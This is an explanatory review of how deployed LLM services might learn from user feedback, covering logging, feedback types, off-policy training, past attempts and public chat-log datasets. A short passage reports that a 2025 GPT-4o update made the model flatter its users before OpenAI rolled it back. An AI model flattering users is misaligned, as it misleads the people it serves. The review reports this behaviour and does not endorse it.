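# Continual learning from user feedback in deployed LLM services, and the scarcity of public interaction logs

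## What does it mean for a deployed language model to learn from its users?

Continual learning from user feedback means repeatedly updating an AI service based on how its own users react to it, so that later answers improve. These services run on large language models (LLMs), programs that write text one small piece, or token, at a time and that underlie chatbots, coding assistants and customer-support agents. The services can store a record of what the user asked, what the service answered and what the user did next. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for memory and learning in LLM services, points out that search engines and recommender systems have long used such records to improve, and describes the practice as relatively new for LLMs.

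### Two places where a service can change

An LLM's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Once training stops, the provider serves the same model to everybody, and ordinary use does not change the weights. The model may well repeat a mistake that many users have already pointed out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers that it does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, and that it releases updated versions under new IDs. ChatGPT, by contrast, has used one name for a series of models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o, a model served in ChatGPT, within about a year of its launch. In both cases, the weights change only when the provider releases a new version.

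A provider can also change a model's answers without any training, by editing the text supplied to it. This text includes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the conversation. It may also include documents for the model to look up, or past interactions that a memory system stores as text and retrieves for later answers. In April 2025, after an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to dampen the behaviour quickly. On the Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model's weights, which took about 24 hours.

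Some researchers leave the model's weights unchanged. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with frozen weights work through tasks and receive feedback only after each task ends. At its weakest, the feedback is a single bit indicating success or failure, much like a customer confirming that a problem is fixed. These agents must store whatever they learn as text. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) divides research on learning from interaction feedback into methods that write to memory and methods that update the weights.

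### The problem in symbols

Ai and colleagues give the problem a compact formal statement. Let θ stand for the weights and M for the stored text. When a user sends a query q, the service returns the answer f(θ, M, q). The user reacts, and s(q, f(θ, M, q)) denotes the reaction. Number the queries in order of arrival. When query number t comes in, the service has already gathered the feedback log

Sₜ₋₁ = { s(qᵢ, f(θᵢ, Mᵢ, qᵢ)) : i = 1, …, t − 1 }

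and the task is to use this log to find weights θₜ and memory Mₜ that make the loss

ℓ(qₜ, f(θₜ, Mₜ, qₜ))

as small as possible. The loss is a number that grows as the answer gets worse. In words: given how people reacted to everything the service has answered so far, change its weights, its stored text or both, so that the next answer is as good as it can be.

The subscripts matter because the feedback concerns queries up to t − 1, while the loss concerns query t, which the service has yet to answer. A service that corrected every answer its users complained about but answered new queries exactly as before would not have learned in this sense.

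The notation leaves out two practical difficulties. A benchmark can compute ℓ from reference answers, but nobody observes ℓ in a live service, so the provider must rely on further reactions. The notation also treats the reaction s as depending only on the query and the answer, but two people can react to the same answer in opposite ways.

### One conversation and the record it leaves

Suppose a bookkeeper asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula that counts the invoices in column B dated after 1 March 2026. The chatbot returns a formula that counts the invoices dated before 1 March. The bookkeeper replies that this counts the earlier invoices instead of the later ones, and that this copy of Excel needs semicolons instead of commas. The chatbot corrects both mistakes. The bookkeeper copies the new formula, clicks the thumbs-up button and closes the window.

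A full log of the exchange would hold one set of entries for each answer, along these lines (all values invented):

| Field | Faulty formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation ID | c-0417 | c-0417 |
| Response ID | r-1 | r-2 |
| Model that answered | version A | version A |
| System instructions | provider's standard text | provider's standard text |
| Retrieved memory | none | none |
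| Messages sent to the model | the question | the question, the faulty formula, the complaint |
| Answer | `=COUNTIF(B:B,"<"&DATE(2026,3,1))` | `=COUNTIF(B:B;">"&DATE(2026;3;1))` |
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Serving probability | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Verbal feedback | the complaint | none |
| Button feedback | none | thumbs up after 9 seconds |
| Behavioural feedback | not copied; new message after 40 seconds | copied; window closed |

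Many of these fields have standard names. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of field names for software that records its own operation, covers the conversation and response IDs, the model requested and the model that answered, the system instructions, the retrieved documents, the messages in both directions and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice of words is). The list includes a warning that messages are likely to contain personal data. Public logs can be much sparser. Each entry in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a released collection of one million chatbot conversations, has a conversation ID, a model name, the text, a language tag and a tag from an automatic moderation tool. That format would preserve the bookkeeper's complaint but not the thumbs-up or the copying.

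The feedback entries reach the log later than the rest, often by a different path. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a text on algorithms that learn by trying options and observing the result, describes the usual arrangement, in which the system records its decision when it acts, records the outcome when it appears, and joins the two through a shared ID. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, built such a system at Microsoft, mainly for choosing which articles to show on news sites. They report that feedback took from seconds to days to arrive, and that because clicks on clickbait come quickly, they can temporarily bias the system towards it. To prevent this, they held every record back for the same length of time before the system learned from it. A chatbot's delays can be worse. If the bookkeeper finds at the end of the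 month that the formula skipped every date stored as text, the provider will learn of the error weeks later, in some other conversation, or never.

The log entry least familiar to outsiders is the serving probability, the probability that the model in service gave to the answer it returned. Agarwal and colleagues log four things for every decision: the context, the action, the reward and the probability of the action. For an LLM, the action is a whole answer, and its probability is the product of each token's probability given the text before it. A 200-token answer in which every token had a 90% chance has a probability below one in a billion, so engineers normally store the logarithm. Anyone who later trains a different model on the log needs this number to correct for the fact that the old model was more likely to give some answers than others. OpenTelemetry's list has no field for it.

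Even a complete log cannot record how a user would have reacted to a response they never saw. The bookkeeper reacted to the formulas on the screen, and nobody knows how they would have reacted to a third version. Agarwal and colleagues call this partial feedback. In their example, a news site cannot learn that a group of readers prefers sports to politics unless it shows them both kinds of story at least some of the time.

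### Verbal, button and behavioural feedback

Verbal feedback is what a user writes in a later message that bears on an earlier answer, such as the bookkeeper's complaint. It is the only part of the record that identifies the error and how to fix it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives the example "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", which reads as a fresh request but implies that the plot fell short. The researchers check each user message after the first for feedback on the model's previous answer, and give it one of six labels. One label is for no feedback, one is for praise, and four are for dissatisfaction, where the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and explains the correction (as the bookkeeper did), or asks for something that was missing.

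Button feedback is a rating that a user deliberately gives by clicking, such as a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a heart. The bookkeeper's thumbs-up shows approval of the corrected formula but not the reason for it. The bookkeeper didn't rate the faulty formula, and the missing click is hard to interpret because many people never use the buttons.

Behavioural feedback is an action that carries information about quality, although the user does not intend it as a rating. Examples include copying an answer, keeping a coding assistant's edit, and leaving. Copying the corrected formula is fairly good evidence that it looked usable. Closing the window is weaker evidence, because people also do that when they give up.

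Researchers have not settled on names for the types of user feedback, and they use the two most common terms, "explicit" and "implicit", in conflicting ways. Ai and colleagues count both written remarks and like or dislike clicks as "explicit" feedback, and use "implicit" for actions such as copying an answer or closing a session. Liu and colleagues call written remarks "implicit" because nobody asked the user for them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, avoid both terms and write of "naturally occurring feedback". Readers therefore have to check whether a result about implicit feedback concerns written remarks or actions.

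The bookkeeper's complaint also contains two corrections that don't apply equally widely. The backwards comparison is a mistake for anyone who asks that question, while the semicolons suit the bookkeeper's own settings. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the same mixture in real conversations. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given useful information about that user, but the model shouldn't be trained to give everyone vegan pasta recipes. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* proposes splitting each message into its parts, so that necessary corrections become default behaviour, conditional ones apply only where the condition holds, and the rest produces no positive update.

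### From the log to an update

Training on a log is on-policy when the log's answers come from the model being trained, and off-policy when they come from a different model. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, a "policy" is whatever chooses the actions. The RLHF Book's *Definitions*, the glossary of Nathan Lambert's textbook on training with human feedback, defines on-policy data in the strict sense as data from exactly the current state of the model. Many people who work on LLMs use the term more loosely, for data from the same version of the model. If the provider updates version A straight after the bookkeeper's conversation, the record is on-policy, at least in the loose sense. If the provider uses the record in the summer to train version B, it is off-policy. Nearly every public log is also off-policy for nearly everyone who downloads it,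 because its answers came from a different model than the one they are training.

Ai and colleagues set up both an off-policy and an on-policy case. In the off-policy case, they generate all the conversations beforehand with the underlying model and feed them to the system in batches. In the on-policy case, the system itself answers a batch of queries, receives feedback and updates before the next batch. Only the on-policy case resembles a live service, where each update changes the answers that people will react to next.

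A reward model is a separate model, trained on past judgements to predict how good an answer is, even one that nobody has rated. It often does this by estimating the probability that a person would prefer one answer to another. Trained on enough thumbs ratings and corrections, it could score a formula that no bookkeeper has seen. Reinforcement learning then uses these scores to update the language model. As OpenAI describes the process, the model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less so. The scores are predictions, and any errors in them carry over to the language model.

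Providers find out whether an update helped by running A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of the service. Random assignment matters because people who choose a new version may differ from those who stay with the old one. OpenAI tries a candidate model on a small number of users and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. An A/B test doesn't itself change the model, but providers can use the results to decide which model everyone gets.

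### What it is easily confused with

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method closest to learning from users, and its name makes the two easy to confuse, but the feedback has mostly come from paid annotators. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes how a laboratory buys their judgements. It agrees detailed instructions with a vendor, which then delivers comparisons between pairs of answers in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a contract of around $500,000. An annotator comparing two formulas for counting invoices has no invoices to count, and so never finds out whether either formula worked. Chatbots do sometimes show ordinary users two answers and ask which is better, but Lambert notes that whether those choices train later models or only evaluate them varies by application.

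"Continual learning" also refers, in an older use, to continued training on new documents so that a model keeps up with changing facts or moves into an unfamiliar field. A provider could improve its model's formulas by training it on the latest Excel manual. This would change θ without using the log S, and nothing in the manual would show that the chatbot gets this particular comparison backwards. Ai and colleagues find many papers on adapting LLMs to new data and far fewer on improving a service from its users' reactions.

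The improvement within the bookkeeper's own conversation is the easiest to mistake for learning. The chatbot produced a better formula after the complaint only because the complaint was now part of its input. Neither θ nor M had changed. Ai and colleagues observe that earlier studies of multi-turn conversation treated such remarks as local context and discarded them once the task was over. If the service had saved a note that this user needs semicolons, M would have changed and the bookkeeper would benefit next time. But the next person to ask for invoices after 1 March would still be likely to receive a formula with the comparison backwards, unless the correction also reached the weights or a memory that all users share.

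## Has learning from users really been neglected, and what explanations are offered?

*MemoryBench* first appeared in October 2025 and came out at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. In it, Ai and colleagues suggest that "one possible reason" papers on improving LLMs from user feedback are so scarce is that no commercial LLM company has released its user logs and no comprehensive benchmark contains user feedback. They offer this conjecture in passing, in a review of related work, and don't count papers or test it against other explanations.

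Their paper also rests on a stronger premise than it needs, that scaling (improving models with more data, parameters and computation) has almost reached its limit. Rapid progress during 2026 has not supported that premise, but the case for learning from users doesn't depend on it. A more capable model might never have got the bookkeeper's comparison backwards, but it still couldn't know that this copy of Excel needs semicolons until somebody told it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, that providers typically throw away useful information. Models already hold an enormous number of conversations, and users' follow-up messages often show what went wrong.

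### Attempts before 2025

Researchers were training language systems on user reactions well before ChatGPT. eBay let customers give one to five stars to machine translations of product titles. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used the ratings of about 69,000 titles, translated from English into Spanish, as a reward for training a model. The training didn't improve the model's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, which went from 28.38 to 28.19. Randomly shuffling the ratings also gave 28.19, so the model was learning nothing from them. Half the titles had five stars, and the customers' average ratings showed no correlation with those of three bilingual experts, who barely agreed with one another. Some customers may have been rating the photograph or the product rather than the translation.

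The same team got better results from behavioural feedback. When a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the team rewarded the model for using the shopper's words. Someone who types "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) should find "candado" in the title, not its near-synonym "cerradura". This raised BLEU to 34.52, but training on the same logged translations without the word-matching reward reached 34.39, so almost all of the gain came from training on eBay's titles. The reward had a larger effect on the share of query words that appeared in the titles, which rose from 63% to 68%.

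*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) attributes the failure to the star ratings, because similar algorithms had worked on eBay data with simulated feedback.

Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a "self-feeding" chatbot that estimated from a person's replies whether they were satisfied. If they were, it kept the person's reply as an example to imitate. If not, it apologised, asked what it should have said, and trained on predicting the answer. For a chatbot that started with 20,000 examples from human conversations, this raised accuracy at picking the right reply out of twenty from 30.3% to 39.7%, but for one that started with all 131,000, accuracy rose only from 44.7% to 46.3%. Fresh feedback helped slightly more than old, as retraining the chatbot halfway through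 collecting feedback added 0.4 points. The users, however, were crowdworkers whom the researchers paid and told to chat naturally.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) had already called the question of how best to learn from real-world feedback "scarcely researched". It suggested a different reason from the one in *MemoryBench*, namely that research environments for reinforcement learning often come with a fixed reward function, which real users don't provide.

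They also explained why the problem is hard. Updating a live system directly from its users' reactions is risky, because some reactions are hostile or misleading. The provider therefore stores the feedback and trains later, off-policy. The standard correction is to maximise

(1/T) Σₜ δₜ · π(yₜ | xₜ) / μ(yₜ | xₜ)

where T is the number of logged answers and δₜ is the user's reaction to answer yₜ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model in training gives that answer to query xₜ with probability π, and μ is the serving probability. Dividing by μ gives more weight to answers that the old model rarely produced.

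In production, however, systems usually return only their most likely answer. μ is then 1 for that answer, and the correction cannot work because users never see any other. This lack of variety matters because there are so many possible answers. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 30,000¹⁰⁰ outputs of 100 tokens, and the user reacts to one. The formula's second weakness is that δ is never negative, so training can raise the total by making every answer with a score above zero more likely, including poor ones. Subtracting the average score from each δ helps, because making below-average answers more likely then lowers the total.

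Meta, the owner of Facebook, next put a chatbot with 175 billion parameters on a website open to adults in the United States, and planned to retrain it on what visitors wrote and clicked (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *BlenderBot 3*). The paper's title describes the chatbot as one that "continually" learns, and according to a footnote, training would take place in large batches, with no updates while people chatted. The team worried about trolls and ran a test in which half the users were trolls. Standard training left an error rate of 31%. Filtering out suspect messages, taking each user's overall record into account, cut it to 12%.

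Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) reported the results of the plan in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. They trained a new version on visitors' feedback and crowdworkers' labels, and evaluators rated 94.4% of its responses as good, against 85.3% for the original. They also released 353,000 conversations containing 155,000 pieces of feedback. BlenderBot 3 was a research demonstration, so the release doesn't contradict the statement that no commercial service has published its logs. But it gave researchers real conversations with real ratings two years before *MemoryBench*. A month later, *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) used even cruder signals, such as whether the person wrote another message.

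### Growth in 2025 and 2026

No full count of the field's papers is available, but at least three on real users' reactions to LLMs came out in 2025 before *MemoryBench*. In May, Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) described a reward model that predicts whether an answer will receive a "love" reaction. In July, Liu and colleagues reported mixed results from training on users' remarks. In September, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) proposed rewards tailored to what each user's past conversations suggest they like.

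At least nine more papers on learning from users or from deployment appeared between February and November 2026. In February, *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) turned users' complaints into written rules for better answers, and *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models on ordinary conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues published their paper in March, the same month as *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), which updates a personal agent while its owner uses it. *Learning on the Job* appeared in July. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* appeared in August, as did *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026), which learns from purchases and from what shoppers say next. Don-Yehiya and colleagues published theirs in September. In November, *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested small models that retrain themselves every night.

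These counts make the claim of neglect harder to sustain for 2026 than for October 2025, although *MemoryBench* still makes it in its conference version. They can't show that the subject's share of AI research has grown, because recent papers are easier to find and the whole field publishes more each year. There is still little research on learning that continues over long periods. Kongsilp points out that researchers usually stop after a few rounds of training at most, test the result on a fixed benchmark, and seldom follow a model through weeks of updates.

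### Rival explanations

Several papers attribute the neglect to the lack of something they themselves provide. Ai and colleagues, who built a benchmark, point to the lack of one, and Kleine Buening and colleagues, who propose a training method, point to a lack of methods. *OpenClaw-RL* introduces software for learning from live interactions, which no existing system of its kind could do, according to its abstract. These explanations may still be right, but the overlap is a reason to ask what each one predicts.

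| Explanation | What one would expect to see if it were the main cause |
|---|---|
| No logs | Research comes from companies, or gathers around the few public logs |
| No benchmark | Papers multiply only after a shared test appears |
| No method | Researchers leave available logs unused, and simple ways of training on them fail |
| Better signals elsewhere | Companies with plenty of logs still prefer annotators and tasks with checkable answers |
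| Fear of regressions | Companies collect feedback but rarely let it change a live model directly |
| No live service | Academics study fixed logs and simulated users, and seldom repeated updates with real people |

The shortage of public logs explains the record fairly well. Julia Kreutzer did the eBay work as an intern at the company, and both BlenderBot papers came from Meta. Newer papers by Liu and colleagues and by Kleine Buening and colleagues rely on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and Kongsilp trained part of a system on labelled extracts from it. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but it doesn't include the probabilities those models assigned to them, so Kleine Buening and colleagues used an approximation that they acknowledge is biased. Still, there is little sign that Meta's release of 155,000 pieces of feedback in 2023 led to a similar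 number of papers, which suggests that access to data was not the only obstacle.

The growth began before *MemoryBench* existed, which suggests that the lack of a benchmark was not the main cause. Other benchmarks have since appeared, including *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) and *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which gives agents long sequences of workplace tasks and checks the outcomes. Real feedback is harder to supply than a benchmark, and even *MemoryBench* uses feedback from simulated users.

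Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest the reverse, that few open datasets of user conversations exist because the community had no effective way to learn from them. This too is only a remark, but one of their experiments gives it some support. When they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate the answers in a set of WildChat conversations, its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 37.9 to 18.9, partly because some of those answers came from older and weaker models. Training on the same conversations with their own method, which compares the model's probabilities before and after it sees the user's next message, raised the score to 46.1.

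*MemoryBench* also suggests a shortage of methods. Ai and colleagues gave several advanced memory systems a simulated version of the feedback that researchers supposedly lack, and none consistently beat a plain search through the stored conversations. The shortage is therefore real, but it can't be the whole cause, because Hancock's team and Meta had workable methods years earlier. Better methods may not bring more open data either, since a company that learns how to improve its model with its logs has one more reason to keep them private.

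Developers may also have had better signals than user feedback. In a 2022 Interconnects post, *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, Lambert ranked paid annotators above ordinary users for the quality of their feedback, but well below them for quantity. Annotators are expensive, but they give clean judgements on questions the developer chose. The translation research supports this view. Kreutzer and colleagues report a significant improvement from a few hundred careful ratings, whereas eBay's tens of thousands of ratings had produced no improvement. In mathematics and programming, software can often verify an answer without human involvement. The argument is weaker for taste and usefulness, which can't be checked this way. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* cautions that annotators who follow written guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users, and *WildReward*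 reports that reward models built from ordinary conversations matched or beat conventional ones. If that result holds more widely, Lambert's 2022 ranking may be out of date.

The fear of making a good model worse is well founded. Kongsilp ran small models through up to a year of simulated days, retraining them every night. Models that judged their own work improved and then got worse. In another condition, a separate model used the user's reaction to select which attempts to learn from, and it counted polite resignation as success. Three of the five runs in that condition collapsed. A provider with millions of customers has good reason to move slowly, and the BlenderBot team's choice of batches over live updates fits that caution. But this fear explains slow adoption by companies better than it explains the lack of papers, since researchers can study forgetting without any users.

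The lack of a live service best explains what is still missing in 2026. Researchers without users of their own can train a model once on a fixed log, but they can't observe how people respond to the updated model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks an LLM to write an email rescheduling a meeting. If the result is excellent, that person may next trust the LLM with a delicate message about their team's direction. The better model then attracts harder requests, so an A/B test may rank it below a model that it beats on a fixed set of prompts.

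Some researchers have built small deployments to study learning from users. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) describes one called MultiRef, a task in which a model learned from its conversations with people over an extended period. The paper reports that the approach still needs to be extended to areas such as summarisation and question answering, where the signals may be harder to read. More often, researchers combine existing conversation logs with simulated users. Kleine Buening and colleagues, for example, used real conversations from WildChat for one round of training, but had other language models play the person when they tested whether a model could keep adapting to someone over hundreds of exchanges.

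## Which user logs are public, and what do they leave out?

Anyone can download several million real conversations with LLMs, many of them with OpenAI's models. Very few of these come from the companies that run the services, so Ai and colleagues have a point when they write that no commercial LLM company has released its user logs. Researchers gathered most of the conversations, either by offering free access to commercial models or by collecting chats that users had made public. The large providers have mostly published statistics rather than logs.

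### Releases by the providers themselves

Among the large technology companies, Meta came closest to releasing user logs from a product when it published the BlenderBot 3 conversations, though these came from a research demonstration. Xu and colleagues could release them because visitors had accepted terms that allowed it. Visitors who clicked thumbs down could choose a reason, such as "off topic" or "nonsensical", which most later collections don't record.

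The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, has released logs from Asta, a set of tools that people use for their own work. The tools find scientific papers and write reports that cite them. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) published 258,935 queries and 432,059 actions from users who had opted in. The actions include opening a section of a report, checking the evidence behind a citation, following a link to a paper and clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users rated fewer than 2% of the reports, and their clicks on links were a better predictor of whether they would come back than their ratings were. The release is close to what Ai and colleagues say is missing, except that the provider isn't commercial.

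Commercial providers tend to publish totals rather than the conversations themselves. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares three such studies, which cover about a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, a million with ChatGPT and 200,000 with Microsoft's Copilot. Anthropic's study is part of its Economic Index, which tracks how people use AI at work. All three companies had a language model match each conversation to an entry in O*NET, a US catalogue of occupations and their tasks, and then reported how common each kind of work was. In such a study, the bookkeeper's exchange from the first section would add one to a count of spreadsheet or accounting tasks. People outside the company couldn't see the complaint that the formula had its comparison backwards, so they couldn't train a model on it.

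### Free access in exchange for data

*WildChat* gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to collect their conversations. The chatbot was hosted on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Visitors were therefore not using OpenAI's commercial service, which has its own instructions, memory and rating buttons. They also weren't typical users, as Ai2, which hosts the collection, warns that the site mainly attracted developers and other people connected with IT.

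*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with private logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The mix of tasks and subjects in WildChat was most similar to that of Copilot's heaviest users. Towards the end of the periods compared, requests to write text made up 55.3% of WildChat conversations but only 11.6% of Copilot's, while simple factual queries made up 16.6% of WildChat conversations and 49.2% of Copilot's.

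Hicke and Tomlinson used WildChat-4.8M, an expanded release that runs to July 2025. Its later months contain huge spikes of near-identical requests, such as translations that follow a fixed template, which suggests that programs sent them. This makes the newest part of WildChat the least useful for studying conversation, and Hicke and Tomlinson left everything from September 2024 onwards out of their main analysis.

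Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, gives visitors free access to models in return for votes on which of two unnamed models answered the same question better. LMSYS-Chat-1M took its million conversations from this site and an earlier demonstration, but doesn't include the votes. Arena published 33,000 conversations with votes in 2023, and LMArena (2025) added 140,000 more. After voting, a visitor can continue the conversation with two new models, which both receive the winning answer as context. One session in the 2025 data has 118 votes. *VisionArena* applies the same method to conversations about images, and includes votes for 30,000 of its 230,000.

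Arena is a partial exception to the claim because it publishes its own users' conversations and feedback. However, its business is evaluating other companies' models, which affects what people ask. Liu and colleagues find more edge cases and badly defined tasks in LMSYS-Chat-1M than in WildChat, and observe that visitors to Arena's site are mainly testing the models. Arena has also released the full history of its leaderboards, but these contain rankings and no conversations.

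The French government runs a similar comparison site. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026, with about 89% of the material in French. Visitors can also react to individual messages. The terms of release let researchers use answers from proprietary models for analysis and evaluation but not for training.

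### Conversations that users made public

People often post their conversations with chatbots, and researchers have also collected these. ShareGPT began as a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. Volunteers contribute theirs to ShareLM through a plugin. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive for the public links that chatbots create when a user shares a conversation. They found 142,808 conversations, including 102,740 from ChatGPT and only 946 from Claude. Unlike those in WildChat, these conversations took place on the commercial services themselves, so some include the sources that the service cited or the code it produced. But people choose what to share, and they probably don't share an ordinary exchange about a formula.

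Users of the social network X can question the chatbot Grok in public. In *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 threads containing about 1.1 million posts, along with each post's like, repost and reply counts. To comply with X's terms, they distribute only the posts' ID numbers, so anyone who wants the text has to fetch it from X. Posts deleted since then will be missing.

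The richest public logs come from programmers, because much of their work is already open. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) found 14,789 sessions with coding agents that developers had exported to public code repositories. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed a logging tool that links each session to the code they eventually saved. These developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. About 59% of the code the agents wrote remained in the saved version.

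The largest collection of this kind comes from a commercial LLM service whose provider made the logs public, although outsiders compiled them into a dataset. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts code, offers a cloud agent that works alone on a task until it opens or updates a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project. In public repositories, anyone can read the agent's log. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 sessions from 40,565 repositories without asking developers to opt in. The logs contain the developer's request, the agent's written reasoning, the commands it ran and a link to the pull request.

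Microsoft researchers studied 13.5 million private coding conversations from GitHub Copilot but reported only aggregate figures, according to Richards and colleagues. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft has published the logs of its general-purpose chatbot.

The table below lists the main collections. The sizes of ShareGPT, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat-4.8M come from Yan and colleagues, who counted fewer than 4.8 million conversations in the downloadable version of WildChat-4.8M.

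| Collection | Size | Dates | Models | How people came to be included | Feedback besides written messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 353,000 conversations | from August 2022 | BlenderBot 3 | US adults who accepted Meta's terms | thumbs, with reasons |
| ShareGPT | 94,145 conversations | 2022–23 | ChatGPT | posted their own chats | none |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations | 2023 | 25 models | visited a free site | none |
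| WildChat | 1 million conversations | 2023 to April 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 | agreed to logging in return for free access | none |
| WildChat-4.8M | 3.2 million conversations | 2023 to July 2025 | adds newer models, such as o1 | as for WildChat | none |
| compar:IA | 600,000 prompts | since October 2024 | 104 models | visited a government site | votes, reactions to messages |
| Asta | 258,935 queries | February to August 2025 | Ai2's research tools | opted in | clicks, thumbs |
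| Arena Human Preference 140K | 140,000 conversations | April to July 2025 | many, in pairs | came to compare models | votes |
| ShareChat | 142,808 conversations | April 2023 to October 2025 | ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude | shared a public link | view and share counts (Perplexity only) |
| GrokSet | 182,707 threads | March to October 2025 | Grok | posted publicly on X | likes, reposts |
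| SWE-chat | almost 18,000 sessions | 2026, still growing | eight coding agents, mostly Claude Code | installed a logging tool | interruptions, code kept or discarded |
| AgentLogs | 635,886 sessions | May 2025 to September 2026 | mostly Claude and GPT models | used the agent in a public repository | fate of the pull request |

### How different the collections are

Several public datasets reuse WildChat conversations, so counting datasets overstates the amount of independent evidence. WildChat-4.8M contains the original WildChat, and other researchers have relabelled WildChat to make new datasets. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies reactions in users' follow-up messages and uses them to construct pairs of preferred and dispreferred answers. WildFB, the dataset behind *WildReward*, rates each answer on a four-step scale according to the user's reaction, so an answer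 the user had to correct ranks below one the user responded to enthusiastically. Both datasets make the feedback easier to train on, but neither adds any users, so any skew towards developers in WildChat carries over.

Datasets collected separately differ more than their descriptions suggest. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to identify which of seven datasets a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. They took 50,000 English conversations from each dataset and removed giveaways such as the placeholders that LMSYS-Chat-1M puts in place of names. The classifier was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% by chance.

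The classifier identified HH-RLHF 86% of the time, more often than any other dataset. Anthropic released HH-RLHF in 2022, and its conversations are with paid crowdworkers, which may explain why it stands out. This is a reason to be cautious about using paid workers in place of real users.

Differences in subject matter account for little of this. Suh and Chang selected conversations from pairs of datasets so that both sides had the same mix of topics, tasks, kinds of follow-up and lengths. The classifier's accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points, to between 75% and 83%, where chance was 50%. The experiment doesn't show which differences in recruitment, dates or incentives are responsible, or which dataset is closest to ordinary use.

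The choice of dataset can also change a study's conclusions. Suh and Chang trained models to imitate the users in each dataset, then had these simulated users ask two assistants for help with mathematics problems. The assistants performed about equally with simulated users trained on WildChat, solving 9.6% and 10.0% of the problems, but with those trained on ShareGPT, the first solved 24.8% and the second 14.4%. A training method that works on one public log may therefore need testing on several others before researchers can conclude that it works for users in general.

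### What is missing

The most obvious gap is in button and behavioural feedback. According to Yan and colleagues, the median conversation in both LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat consists of one question and one answer. In at least half of these conversations, then, the user never wrote a second message and so gave no written feedback. Some of these users will have copied the answer and left satisfied, and others will have given up, but the logs don't show which. A model trained on written reactions therefore learns only from the users who replied.

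Likes on X are a poor substitute for feedback from the person who asked, because onlookers can also like a post. Many of the most common topics in GrokSet are political, such as Nigerian elections and the war in Ukraine. Within the same thread, Grok's posts received about 8% fewer likes and 38% fewer replies than people's posts, which Migliarini and colleagues tentatively attribute to Grok's neutral tone and lack of a social identity. A model trained to get more likes might learn to take sides before it learned to be accurate.

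Few collections let researchers follow the same person for months. WildChat has only a scrambled form of each user's IP address, which doesn't reliably identify a person because people in one office may share an address and one person may use several. Arena's 2023 release had anonymised user IDs, but the only ID in the field list for the 2025 release is for the session. Haddad and colleagues used internal identifiers to study which Asta users came back, but left the identifiers out of the published data to protect privacy, so outsiders can't repeat that analysis. AgentLogs is an exception because it links sessions to GitHub accounts.

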